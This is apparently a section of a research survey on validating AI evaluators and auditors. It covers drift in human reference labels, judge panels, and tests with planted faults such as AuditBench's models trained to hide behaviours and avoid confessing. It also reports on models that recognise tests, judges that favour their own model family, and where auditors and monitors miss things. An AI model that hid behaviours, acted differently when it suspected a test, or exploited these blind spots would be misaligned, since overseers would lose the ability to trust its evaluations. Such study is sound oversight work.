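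*Weighting unequal judges.* Some methods try to improve a panel by giving better judges more weight. *Who can we trust?* (2026) does this without human labels. Each judge $k$ compares pairs of texts and gives a probability that text $i$ is better than text $j$. The method models this probability as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the texts' estimated qualities and $\sigma_k$ is larger for a noisier judge. It estimates the qualities and all the $\sigma_k$ together, choosing the values that best explain every comparison. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A fits no single ranking, so it tends to get a large $\sigma_k$ and little influence.

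On a set of human-rated summaries, the weighted ranking matched people's judgments better than an unweighted one. A judge's estimated reliability correlated at 0.72 with its agreement with people, so consistency was a fairly good guide to accuracy on this set. But a judge that always prefers the more flattering text is perfectly consistent, and this method could give it a large weight. If most of the panel shares that preference, the estimated ranking will reflect it. Human labels do not necessarily correct a panel's shared errors. Kohli found that standard methods of weighting votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to such errors, even with access to the correct answers.

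Changing the voting rule can help when judges share an error whose direction is known. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes 14 models that judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Majority voting reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback only from 17.6 to 14.8 percentage points. Rejecting feedback whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges objected reduced it to 2.8 points. That threshold suits a panel of lenient judges, and a stricter panel would need a different threshold.

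Developers therefore need labelled cases both to measure the judges and to choose a voting rule. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the rule on a small set of trusted examples before applying it to new data. AICET went further and estimated each judge's error rates from five human-labelled sets of feedback, which reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. The labelling took about 200 person-hours. If the judges later drift together, those estimates go out of date, as a single evaluator's would, and agreement among the judges would not reveal the drift.

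## Changes in the human judgments used as the reference

Calibration treats people's labels as a fixed reference, but people's standards can change too, and a measure of agreement can't show whether the evaluator or the reviewers changed. Suppose an evaluator and its reviewers flag the same 20 replies out of 100. A year later, the reviewers have become stricter and flag 30, including the original 20. The evaluator hasn't changed, but its measured sensitivity has fallen from 100% to 67%. Suppose instead that both have stopped flagging harmful flattery, which made up 10 of the original 20. They still agree on every reply, so calibration shows no drift.

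Developers can tell these cases apart by having the evaluator and the reviewers judge the same replies again, then comparing each one's new verdicts with its earlier ones. Reviewers are harder to retest than software because they remember replies and their answers vary from day to day.

### One repeated idea

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* used a repeated idea to separate changes in the raters from changes in what they rated. In each of two waves, a median of 23 days apart, 63 researchers at Duke University scored seven research ideas. Six came from an AI system. The seventh, the *control*, came from a published paper in the rater's field and was the same in both waves, but the raters did not know it would be repeated. They scored every idea on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

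Between the waves, the experimenters calibrated an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings. They adjusted its score on each criterion to match people's scores, then fitted the weights that best predicted the overall score. The calibrated evaluator chose six ideas for each rater from the same pool of 100 as the first six.

These new selections scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, which looks like a benefit of calibration. But the control had risen by 0.44 points. If $A$ is the average score of the AI ideas and $C$ that of the control, the corrected gain is

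$$(A_2 - A_1) - (C_2 - C_1) = 0.29 - 0.44 = -0.15$$

The subtraction removes any change in the raters that affected both kinds of idea equally. The published estimate, before rounding, is −0.156, with a 95% interval from −0.766 to 0.454.

The whole gain could still be real after correcting for drift, because the interval for the corrected gain contains 0.29 as well as zero. The experimenters' conclusion that the gain disappears is therefore too strong. The raters' standards also may not have changed, since the interval for the control's rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01. Given the spread of these results, a study would need roughly 550 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.29 after correction.

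A single person's second rating of a single idea is very noisy. An individual's score had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the change could be distinguished from measurement error. Subtracting each rater's change in the control therefore removes some drift but adds a lot of noise. More controls per rater would reduce this noise, but the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes.

A single control also can't show whether the AI ideas would have drifted by the same amount, and there is some reason to doubt that they would. On average, 2.78 of each rater's six AI ideas appeared in both waves and so served as accidental controls. Among the ideas that appeared in only one wave, the second set scored 0.57 points higher than the first. The overall gain was only 0.29, so the repeated AI ideas' scores must have hardly changed on average. In a separate group of 24 people who rated all seven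 ideas twice, scores rose by only 0.13 points, with an interval that included zero. If only the control drifted, subtracting its rise from the AI ideas' scores overcorrects them.

The control also cannot show why a rating changed. Raters may have grown used to the questionnaire, compared the control with the AI ideas they had seen, or changed their minds about what makes good research. The weight they gave each criterion did not change detectably, which suggests that, at least over a few weeks, their leniency changed more than their values.

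### Many unchanged models

A much larger dataset gives clearer evidence that people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can prefer either answer, call a tie or reject both as bad. The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024 and cover only pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. That share averaged 17.1% over the period.

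New voters can't account for all of this, because votes from the same network address also became harsher. A network address is the closest the data come to identifying a person. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts reduced the trend only to 1.63 points. But the data don't include the prompts, so visitors may have asked harder questions in ways that these controls missed.

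People's preferences between two answers changed less than their willingness to accept either one. Among votes that chose one of the answers, the stronger model's share fell in the first months of the data but showed no trend in 2024. This suggests that changing standards affect an evaluator less when it is calibrated on choices between two answers than when it is calibrated on pass-or-fail labels.

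The same data show how two changes can hide each other. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. A developer who tracked only the rejection rate would have missed most of the models' progress.

To remove the drift, Chen and colleagues took 18 of the unchanged models in turn. They estimated each month's change in harshness from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on pairs that did. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, though four models still had a significant trend. This is the same subtraction as in the control idea, but it uses many references, so the result doesn't depend on any one of them.

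The method removes only drift that the references share. If visitors had grown tired of flattery in particular, the ratings of references that seldom flattered would not have reflected it, and a flattering model would still have looked worse than before after the correction. The direction of drift also varies. Arena's visitors became harsher, whereas the Duke researchers, if they changed at all, became more generous, so developers can't use a standard correction instead of measuring the drift.

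### Criteria that change during grading

People may also revise what they are looking for, a change for which *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *criteria drift*. In that study, nine practitioners who build software on language models evaluated a model that extracted well-known names from 100 tweets. They used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades and selects the automated checks that best match those grades.

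Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. One participant instead twice gave a bad grade only to be consistent with previous grades, so labels that misstated this person's view would have passed a consistency check.

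Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot settle their criteria completely before they see outputs. A study of nine people in sessions of about an hour can show that this happens, but not how common it is or whether the new criteria last. It is also unclear whether the two participants in the proper-noun case corrected a rule that was too strict or lowered their standard to suit what the model usually produced. Lowering the standard would be serious in an alignment evaluation, since reviewers who read hundreds of mildly flattering replies could stop counting mild flattery as a fault.

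Later work has mostly built on the finding without testing it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool that derives criteria from the outputs, and *RubricCraft* (2026) names EvalGen as its closest precedent. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) comes closer to testing the finding independently. Between rounds, its human evaluators reinterpreted the criteria for judging chatbot answers, and they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. The Duke researchers' weights, by contrast, stayed stable, but the researchers had a fixed list of criteria with written scales, whereas EvalGen's users could write their own criteria. Detailed scales may limit criteria drift, but nobody seems to have compared the two conditions directly.

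### When people follow the evaluator

Human standards can also move towards the evaluator's. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. Language models then scored significantly higher against this group's labels than against those from people who worked alone.

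The suggestions did not save time, but people who saw them generally felt more confident in their work. These people failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those who saw no suggestions, so screening out inattentive reviewers would not have solved the problem. Reviewers who see a drifting evaluator's verdicts could therefore drift with it, but comparing their judgments with labels collected earlier, without suggestions, would reveal the change.

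### Three ways to respond

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe "one-directional" calibration, in which engineers may change the evaluator to match the labels but never the labels to match the evaluator. Their company, Forum AI, builds evaluators of how AI models report the news. Experts first draft standards, apply them to examples and revise any that cause persistent disagreement, so much of the criteria drift can happen before the standards are final. About 65% of the test prompts are meant to stay the same from one evaluation to the next.

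Keeping the standards fixed makes changes in the evaluator easy to detect, but it also preserves any mistakes in the standards. One of Forum AI's rules counts a refusal to argue a perspective that the user asked for as a failure of neutrality. If experts later rejected that rule, an evaluator that still followed it would keep its high score.

Developers can relabel old cases under the new standard to test old and new evaluators against what people want now. They have to relabel the whole set or a random sample, because relabeling only the cases where the evaluator disagrees with people can make the evaluator look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator disagrees with 100 of 1,000 labels, and reviewers recheck those 100 and change 30 to match the evaluator. Agreement rises from 90% to 93% although the evaluator hasn't changed, and any mistakes that people and the evaluator share remain in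 the other 900. Overwriting the old labels also destroys the evidence of how the standard changed.

For human ratings, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting two measures, one held to a fixed standard and one that follows current users. The equivalent for evaluators is to score each version of the evaluator against both the original and the updated labels. In the following example, people have relabelled 100 cases and changed their verdict on 12.

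| | Agreement with old labels | Agreement with new labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old evaluator | 90% | 82% |
| New evaluator | 84% | 92% |

A developer who compared each evaluator only with the labels of its own time would see agreement rise from 90% to 92% and conclude that little had changed. The full table shows that the evaluator's verdicts changed along with the human labels. On the 88 cases whose labels stayed the same, the old evaluator is right 80 times and the new one 82 times. On the other 12, the old evaluator gives the old verdict 10 times, and the new evaluator gives the new verdict 10 times. Compiling the full table is the most informative of the three responses, but it requires as much labelling as the second and doesn't settle which standard is right.

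### Authorised changes and errors

The same table could result from a successful update or from value drift that has spread to the reviewers, depending on how the standard changed. A change is authorised if the people responsible for the standard decided on it, gave reasons other than the evaluator's scores, and stated which cases it should affect. The last condition can be tested. If a developer decides to treat flattery of distressed users more strictly, nearly all of the 12 changed labels should involve such users. If half of them concern cyberattacks, something else has changed too.

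An authorised standard can still be wrong, and people's judgment can improve without authorisation. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) found that one-time ratings can miss changes of mind that happen after people act on a model's output. Someone who follows advice they liked learns something relevant about it, so their later rating may well be better. A developer who sees this pattern has a reason to propose a new standard, but should still decide on it openly before retraining the evaluator.

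People often judge the same answers differently without having changed their values. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. Choices they had first marked as only "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left such judgments out of their model tests. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 44 cases in which a person had scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot and only one to a genuine but unsettled view, though this classification rests on their own reading of each exchange. One person had given a routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100, and fitting a new evaluator to the latest of these would be a mistake.

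Removing inconsistent raters can change the reference standard. In a second dataset, which contained harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who added such a filter as routine data cleaning would change the standard unintentionally.

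Changing the mix of reviewers can have the same effect. Suppose one group of reviewers flags 30% of replies and another flags 10%. If the first group's share of the work grows from half to four fifths, the overall rate rises from 20% to 26%, even though no reviewer's standards have changed. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving part of every batch to two raters to estimate how strict each one is, and treating each version of an AI judge as a separate rater. This overlap can't reveal whether all the raters have become stricter together, so developers also need repeated cases.

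Groups can also disagree for more than one reason. Some people take "helpful" to mean informative, and others take it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people who apply their own reading consistently will pass every repeat test, so developers have to find such differences by interviewing raters or comparing groups' answers item by item. A clearer rubric may resolve these differences in interpretation, but it won't help if the groups understand the word in the same way and want different things. Somebody then has to choose whose judgment counts or keep separate labels for each group. Goldfarb and colleagues refer such disputes to a larger panel, which takes a majority vote if it can't agree. They acknowledge that single labels hide real ambiguity and that equally qualified experts might have set different targets.

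Changes in the reference judgments matter most when the original labels were wrong. Suppose the first reviewers accepted harmful flattery, and developers put their labels in an anchor set. An evaluator that accepts flattery would score perfectly on those cases, while a successor that correctly flagged it would appear to have drifted. Developers who keep the reasons for each label, including the objections of outvoted reviewers, can at least check whether the successor or the original label is wrong.

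## Testing evaluators on cases with known answers

Labels can be wrong or go out of date, so developers also test evaluators on cases they built to have known properties. They can write a transcript that contains a particular violation, or train a model to misbehave in a particular way, and then check whether the evaluator detects it. This is a form of verification because the developers know the correct answer from how they built the case.

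### Three checks on one judge

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied models that learn from narrow bad advice, such as reckless financial tips, and then give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish didn't count. Nadaf tested the judge in three ways before relying on its scores.

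| Check | What the judge should do | Result | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Score a misaligned answer near 0 and an aligned one near 100 | 0 and 95 | Wrong model loaded, scale reversed, scores misread |
| Known misaligned model | Find at least 15% of its answers misaligned | 24% | Judge too lenient to register the effect |
| Original model, before fine-tuning | Flag none of its answers | 0 of 400 | Judge that flags ordinary answers |

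The reference answers are good at exposing gross faults. One method of reading the judge's scores would have kept only the first digit, turning a coherence score of 85 into 8. Every answer would then have failed the coherence requirement, and the misalignment rate would have been zero, with no error message. Nadaf found this fault with a separate diagnostic, but the reference answers would also have revealed it. The check on the original model would have missed it, because that model's expected misalignment rate was zero.

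Nadaf set the 15% threshold in advance and would have stopped the experiment if the judge had fallen below it. The judge flagged 24% of the answers, but that is not its sensitivity, because nobody knows how many were really misaligned. If 48% were, the judge missed at least half of them and still passed. The 400 clean answers are good evidence against frequent false alarms. If they were independent, they would rule out a false-alarm rate above about 0.75% with 95% confidence, but they cover only eight questions, so the evidence is weaker than that.

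A small shift in the judge's standard could pass all three checks. In a later run, the judge scored more than four fifths of a misaligned model's answers either 20 or 30, and only the 20s counted as misaligned. A successor that sometimes gave 30 where this judge gave 20 would report much less misalignment. It could still score the reference answers at 0 and 95, and the second check would fail only if the rate fell below 15%.

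The checks also cover only the kinds of misalignment that appear in their examples. An evaluator that misses harmful flattery but catches everything else would pass if neither the reference answers nor the misaligned model flattered anyone. Nadaf acknowledges a related circularity in that the same judge helped screen the test questions. If the judge couldn't recognise some kind of misalignment, the screening would probably have removed the questions that provoke it.

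### Validating Bloom and Petri

*Bloom*, an open-source tool, generates many scenarios about one behaviour and measures how often a model shows it. To check its judge against people, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, the highest of the judges they tried, compared with 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.74 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1 and 0.56 to 0.87 for Sonnet 4.5, so it is uncertain which of the two agrees better with people.

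A rank correlation can't reveal uniform leniency. Gupta and colleagues also sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the extremes. They saw no systematic error in the few large disagreements, which involved heavy jargon or borderline behaviour. However, they had refined the judge's instructions by studying the failures of these same two models, which probably helped both.

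In a second test of Bloom, researchers instructed Claude models to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery or growing emotionally close to the user, and hid the instruction from the judge. Bloom then ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the same model unaltered. It clearly separated the two for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, but the transcripts showed that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so the judge had not missed the behaviour.

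The auditor also affected the results. For a model told to become increasingly enthusiastic, most auditors produced conversations that scored about 6 points higher than the unaltered model's. With GPT-5 as the auditor and the same judge, the difference was only 1 point. When a planted behaviour goes undetected, a developer therefore has to read the transcripts to find out whether the judge missed it or the auditor never elicited it.

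Petri has had less validation of this kind. In the original release, Anthropic reported how well judges agreed with each other and with themselves, but gave no score against human labels. It warned that the judge may miss subtle misalignment and flag harmless behaviour. During development, judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned despite explicit rubric instructions not to. Adding categories such as "disappointing behavior" seemed to reduce this, apparently because judges could flag the behaviour there instead.

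*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gives newer figures for agreement between judges. Three models (GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3) scored the same audits, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 for harmful compliance, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.75 for sycophancy. GLM and Kimi ranked the transcripts very similarly, with correlations of about 0.9, while MiniMax's correlations with them ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. MiniMax may be the weakest of the three judges, or the other two may share a bias. Agreement statistics can't distinguish these explanations, but testing the judges on transcripts with planted violations could.

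The tools have changed since their first validation, and Petri 3.0 now incorporates Bloom. Anthropic's announcement describes more realistic tests and a more adaptable design, but it does not report a new comparison of the judge with people. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the judge scores the chosen behaviour from 1 to 10. It also rates how realistic the scenario was and whether the model seemed aware of being tested. The correlation of 0.86 applies only to Opus 4.1 with Bloom's 2025 instructions.

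### Testing auditors on hidden behaviours

An auditing agent has a harder task than a judge, because it has to find the problem before anyone can score it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test such agents. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and gave each model one of 14 behaviours, including deference to users who are wrong and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Many of the models readily confessed, so Sheshadri and colleagues then trained them not to, using one of two methods.

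The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a target model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

Giving the investigator summaries of Petri audits lowered its success to 30.9% and changed which behaviours it found. The investigator identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri, but it identified a strong concern with animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Investigators with the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's default scenarios mostly involve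 high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours resemble, so this result mainly tests those scenarios and only indirectly tests Petri's judge.

Investigators could misread even clear evidence. Petri's summaries of one model described its growing enthusiasm, but investigators mistook this for sycophancy. Sensitivity also varied greatly with how a model had been trained. Averaged across tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on example conversations and more strongly trained not to confess. A developer who tested an auditor only on the easiest type would therefore have overestimated its success rate on the hardest by more than a factor of two.

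AuditBench provides much less evidence about specificity, because every model has a hidden behaviour and the investigator is not penalised for the nine wrong guesses in a set of ten. To measure false alarms, developers would have to include models with no planted behaviour and count how often the auditor reports one. They would also have to check that those models did not have the behaviour anyway, as the self-promotion result shows.

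### Changing one detail at a time

A *paired test* gives an evaluator two versions of a transcript that differ in one detail. If the detail is morally irrelevant, such as who wrote the reply, the verdict should stay the same. Developers don't need to know the correct verdict, so they can run this test on unlabelled transcripts.

Suppose an evaluator judges 100 transcripts twice, once with its own model family named as the author and once with a competitor named. It flags 18 only when the competitor is named and 4 only when its own family is named. Random noise would change verdicts about equally often in each direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 4 times in 1,000. The evaluator therefore appears to favour its own family. If the previous version's changes had split 11 and 11, the difference between the versions would be strong evidence of value drift,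 even though both changed their verdict on 22 transcripts.

The test that found Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly lenient towards supposed Claude transcripts used this design. Gupta and colleagues used a variant in which a model chooses the best of several comparable options, one labelled as its own work. Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as Anthropic's earlier test. When Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, it favoured itself less, mainly because it noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. The ranking also changed considerably with how much the model running the test was allowed to reason, so developers should keep that setting fixed when comparing successive versions.

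If the detail is morally relevant, the verdict should change in a known direction. For example, developers can take an honest reply to a distressed user, add harmful flattery and change nothing else. An evaluator that passes both versions either failed to detect the flattery or did not penalize it. This test would expose evaluator B, which missed all the harmful flattery in the earlier example.

Tests that change irrelevant details show what an evaluator favours without good reason, and tests that change relevant details show which faults it misses. Both are needed, because an evaluator that gives every transcript a 5 passes all tests of the first kind, and one that reacts to any change can do well on the second kind.

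Researchers have more often changed relevant details to test the models being evaluated than to test the evaluators. In one set of Petri scenarios, Anthropic had models discover wrongdoing by their company. In a variant, the company was secretly dumping clean water that the documents described as safe. The models tried to report the company less often in the harmless version, but some still did, which suggests that they were partly responding to the story's resemblance to real wrongdoing. A judge could make the same mistake by treating any secretive company as guilty.

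*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) uses paired tests to examine judges that listen to speech. The correct answers follow from how the researchers constructed the items. Five people tried each of two tasks, scoring between 88% and 92% on one and between 62% and 100% on the other. The researchers suspect that the listeners' backgrounds explain the wider spread. A judge may not be faulty if it fails an item that careful listeners also fail, so people still need to check the constructed answers.

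Whether a detail is irrelevant can also depend on the case. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, to treat young patients more aggressively and to give Asian patients lower doses. They measured each bias with two sets of medical questions that differed only in the patient's gender, age or race. If a model gives the biased answer to a share $r$ of one set and $r_c$ of the other, the difference $r - r_c$ measures how much the detail affects its answers. A model that diagnosed arthritis in everyone would have high values for both but a difference near zero. Age can be a good medical reason for a different treatment, however, so someone has to select cases in which it is not.

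The known answer can also be less certain than it seems when the pair consists of two models. Nadaf fine-tuned some models on insecure code and others on the same code presented as teaching material. Other researchers had earlier found that training on the insecure code caused broad misalignment, while training on the teaching version largely did not. Nadaf's judge flagged 1.8% to 5.2% of answers from the insecure-code models and 4.5% to 8.0% from the teaching-material models. Nadaf treats this as a limit of the judge at this model size, but the two kinds of model may not have behaved differently.

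### From planted faults to real ones

An evaluator that reliably detects planted faults may still miss faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models acquired each behaviour through narrow, deliberate training, which changes a small and fairly recognisable part of a model. A fault that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be more diffuse and harder to find.

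A planted fault can also be harder to find if the training that planted it damaged the model. Wang and colleagues re-examined published test models and found that some had lost much of their ability to converse or explain themselves. One of these models could apply a hidden rule for buying cars but gave no reasons when asked, so an auditor learned less from it than from a retrained version with the same rule. Planted faults are therefore not always easier to detect than natural ones, and an evaluator may be more or less sensitive in practice than it was on one set of test models.

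Wang and colleagues limit the damage by averaging the altered model's weights with the original's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{altered}}$$

At $q = 0$ the model is the original, and at $q = 1$ it has the full planted behaviour. Developers could use intermediate values to make weaker versions of the same fault and find the weakest one that an evaluator detects. They would learn more from this than from a single pass or fail, since real faults are often mild.

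A stronger fault is not always easier to detect, though. When Nadaf pushed a model's internal activity further towards misalignment, the measured misalignment rate rose to 45%. With one more push, the rate fell to about 5%, because nearly all the answers became incoherent and only coherent answers could count as misaligned. Of the few answers that were still coherent, 87% were misaligned.

Known cases lose their value if the evaluator learns the answers. AuditBench's models and behaviours are public, so a future investigator may have been trained on descriptions of them. Each of the 14 behaviours appears in the same number of models, so an investigator that submitted the same ten behaviours every time would succeed in 10/14, or 71%, of runs without asking the target any questions. That is a higher rate than the best tool achieved. Developers can keep some cases private, or generate new ones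 for each test as Bloom does, but new cases are less comparable from one version to the next. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom's scenarios may also end up in training data and help models recognise the tests.

A model with a planted behaviour may behave well if it notices that it is being tested, leaving the evaluator nothing to find. Test recognition can become more common during training even if the test stays the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a reinforcement-learning run in which the recognition rate rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one, with the model speculating about how its answers would be scored.

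For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes produced a median 47.3% drop in how often Claude models showed awareness of a test. Anthropic had no concrete evidence about whether models recognized tests without saying so. The changes also made the opportunities for misconduct less obvious, and some models overlooked them. A lower misconduct score could therefore mean that a model had missed an opportunity rather than resisted it.

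Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions off partway and had an auditor continue them. A judge compared each audit with a real session and chose the more realistic one. It chose the continued sessions 42% of the time, about as often as the original sessions they came from (43%), but chose Petri scenarios built from scratch only 29% of the time. In 900 continued sessions, the models never asserted that they were being tested and seemed to suspect it in five. The realism comparison used only ten original sessions. All the sessions involved coding, so the results may not apply to conversations about health or politics.

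The evaluator that produces these realism scores can also be biased. Anthropic found evidence that a realism judge can use harmfulness as a shortcut, assuming that the more harmful of two situations is the test, so a low realism score does not prove that a scenario contains a technical giveaway. Claude models often similarly mistake real but harmful situations for tests, so a model may behave unusually well in some real emergencies.

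These studies all measured whether the models being evaluated recognised tests. An evaluator could also recognise a test, for example because the planted violations are more blatant than real ones or because every test transcript has the same format. It might then apply the rubric more carefully than usual. Developers can make recognition less likely by mixing known cases with ordinary transcripts and using the same format for both.

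### Looking inside the evaluator

An evaluator's internal representations could help explain why it fails a test. If it starts passing flattering replies, its internal activity might show whether it detects the flattery but gives it no weight, which would be closer to a change in values, or no longer detects it, which would be closer to a loss of ability. Developers could also compare the evaluator's activity on two copies of a transcript with different author names, then suppress the difference in activity and see whether the scores become equal.

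Results on evaluated models give some reason to think this could work. Nadaf found a pattern of activity that distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one in a model that had not yet received any bad advice. Blocking it throughout training reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. But the block also removed the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so a similar intervention on an evaluator might change more than its bias.

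Internal tools have been less reliable in practice. In AuditBench, five such tools raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models trained more strongly against confessing. One tool, which breaks internal activity into recognisable features, helped the investigator find a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. With two tools that only sampled the model's text, the investigator found it in 15.

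The performance of internal tools also depends on the test models. Wang and colleagues found that, across 19 small models, a tool for reading words from a model's intermediate layers worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). None of these experiments examined the internals of a judge or an investigator, so using such tools to detect value drift in evaluators is still a proposal. It would also require access to the evaluator's weights, which developers don't have when they rent a judge from another company.

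## Rules for updating or replacing an evaluator

Tests with known answers can show where an evaluator fails, but developers still have to decide when to replace it and which successor to accept. If they set the rules for these decisions in advance and base them on evidence that the outgoing evaluator did not produce, the successor is less likely to inherit that evaluator's preferences.

### Changing the evaluator only at set times

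Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a program that improves AI agents together with the evaluators that score them. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is useful, and to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that each species has to adapt to competitors that are also evolving. An AI "meta-agent" repeatedly edits the code and prompts of the agents and evaluators, but doesn't retrain the language models they run on. The program changes evaluators as follows:

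1. One evaluator scores all the agents for a set period and stays frozen throughout.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces challengers and scores them on an anchor set with human or objective labels, such as 100 research papers with known accept or reject decisions.
3. At the end of the period, the evaluator with the highest cautious score on the anchor set takes over. The incumbent wins ties.
4. The program discards the scores that depended on the old evaluator, and a new period begins.

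The meta-agent sees results only from a separate training set, and a third set measures the final results after the search ends. But the anchor set does not stay fully independent, because each replacement favours challengers that happen to suit the anchor cases.

### The cautious score

A challenger that has judged only a few cases may have a high score by luck. Iacob and colleagues therefore rank evaluators by a low estimate of their accuracy. Suppose an evaluator has judged $s$ anchor cases correctly and $f$ incorrectly. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, its accuracy now has the probability distribution Beta($1+s$, $1+f$). The cautious score is the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value $q$ for which

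$$\frac{\int_0^q x^s(1-x)^f\,dx}{\int_0^1 x^s(1-x)^f\,dx} = 0.05$$

Under these assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the evaluator's true accuracy is above $q$.

| Correct verdicts | Share correct | Cautious score |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.64 |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 0.73 |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 0.84 |

A challenger with 9 of 10 correct therefore loses to an incumbent with 80 of 100. If the challenger keeps that accuracy over 100 cases, it wins easily. The program considers only candidates with at least five results, and even one with five out of five correct would lose to this incumbent.

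Cautious scores protect against small samples but not against luck in general. When two evaluators have judged the same number of cases, the cautious scores rank them exactly as their raw scores do, so 81 of 100 beats 80 of 100. Suppose the incumbent has 80 of 100 correct and ten challengers each have a true accuracy of only 75%. Each challenger has about a 10% chance of getting 81 or more right. If their results are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them will do so and replace a better evaluator.

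### What a replacement can cost

Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from one such mistake. Let $Q(e)$ be evaluator $e$'s exact score on the anchor set and $b(e)$ the estimate that the program uses. Suppose every estimate is within $\eta$ of the exact score. The new evaluator has the highest estimate, so

$$Q(\text{new}) \;\ge\; b(\text{new}) - \eta \;\ge\; b(\text{old}) - \eta \;\ge\; Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

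The first and last steps each allow for one estimation error, and the middle step holds because the new evaluator had the higher estimate. For example, with $\eta = 0.03$, an incumbent with an exact score of 0.80 might have an estimate of 0.77, while a challenger with an exact score of 0.745 has an estimate of 0.775. The challenger replaces the incumbent, and the exact score falls by 5.5 points, just within the limit of 6.

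The limit is looser for the cautious score than this example suggests. The score is deliberately set below the observed share of correct judgments, by about 7 points for an evaluator with 80 of 100 correct, so $\eta$ has to cover that margin as well as sampling error. Much of the margin cancels when two evaluators have judged similar numbers of cases, so the typical loss should be much smaller than the limit.

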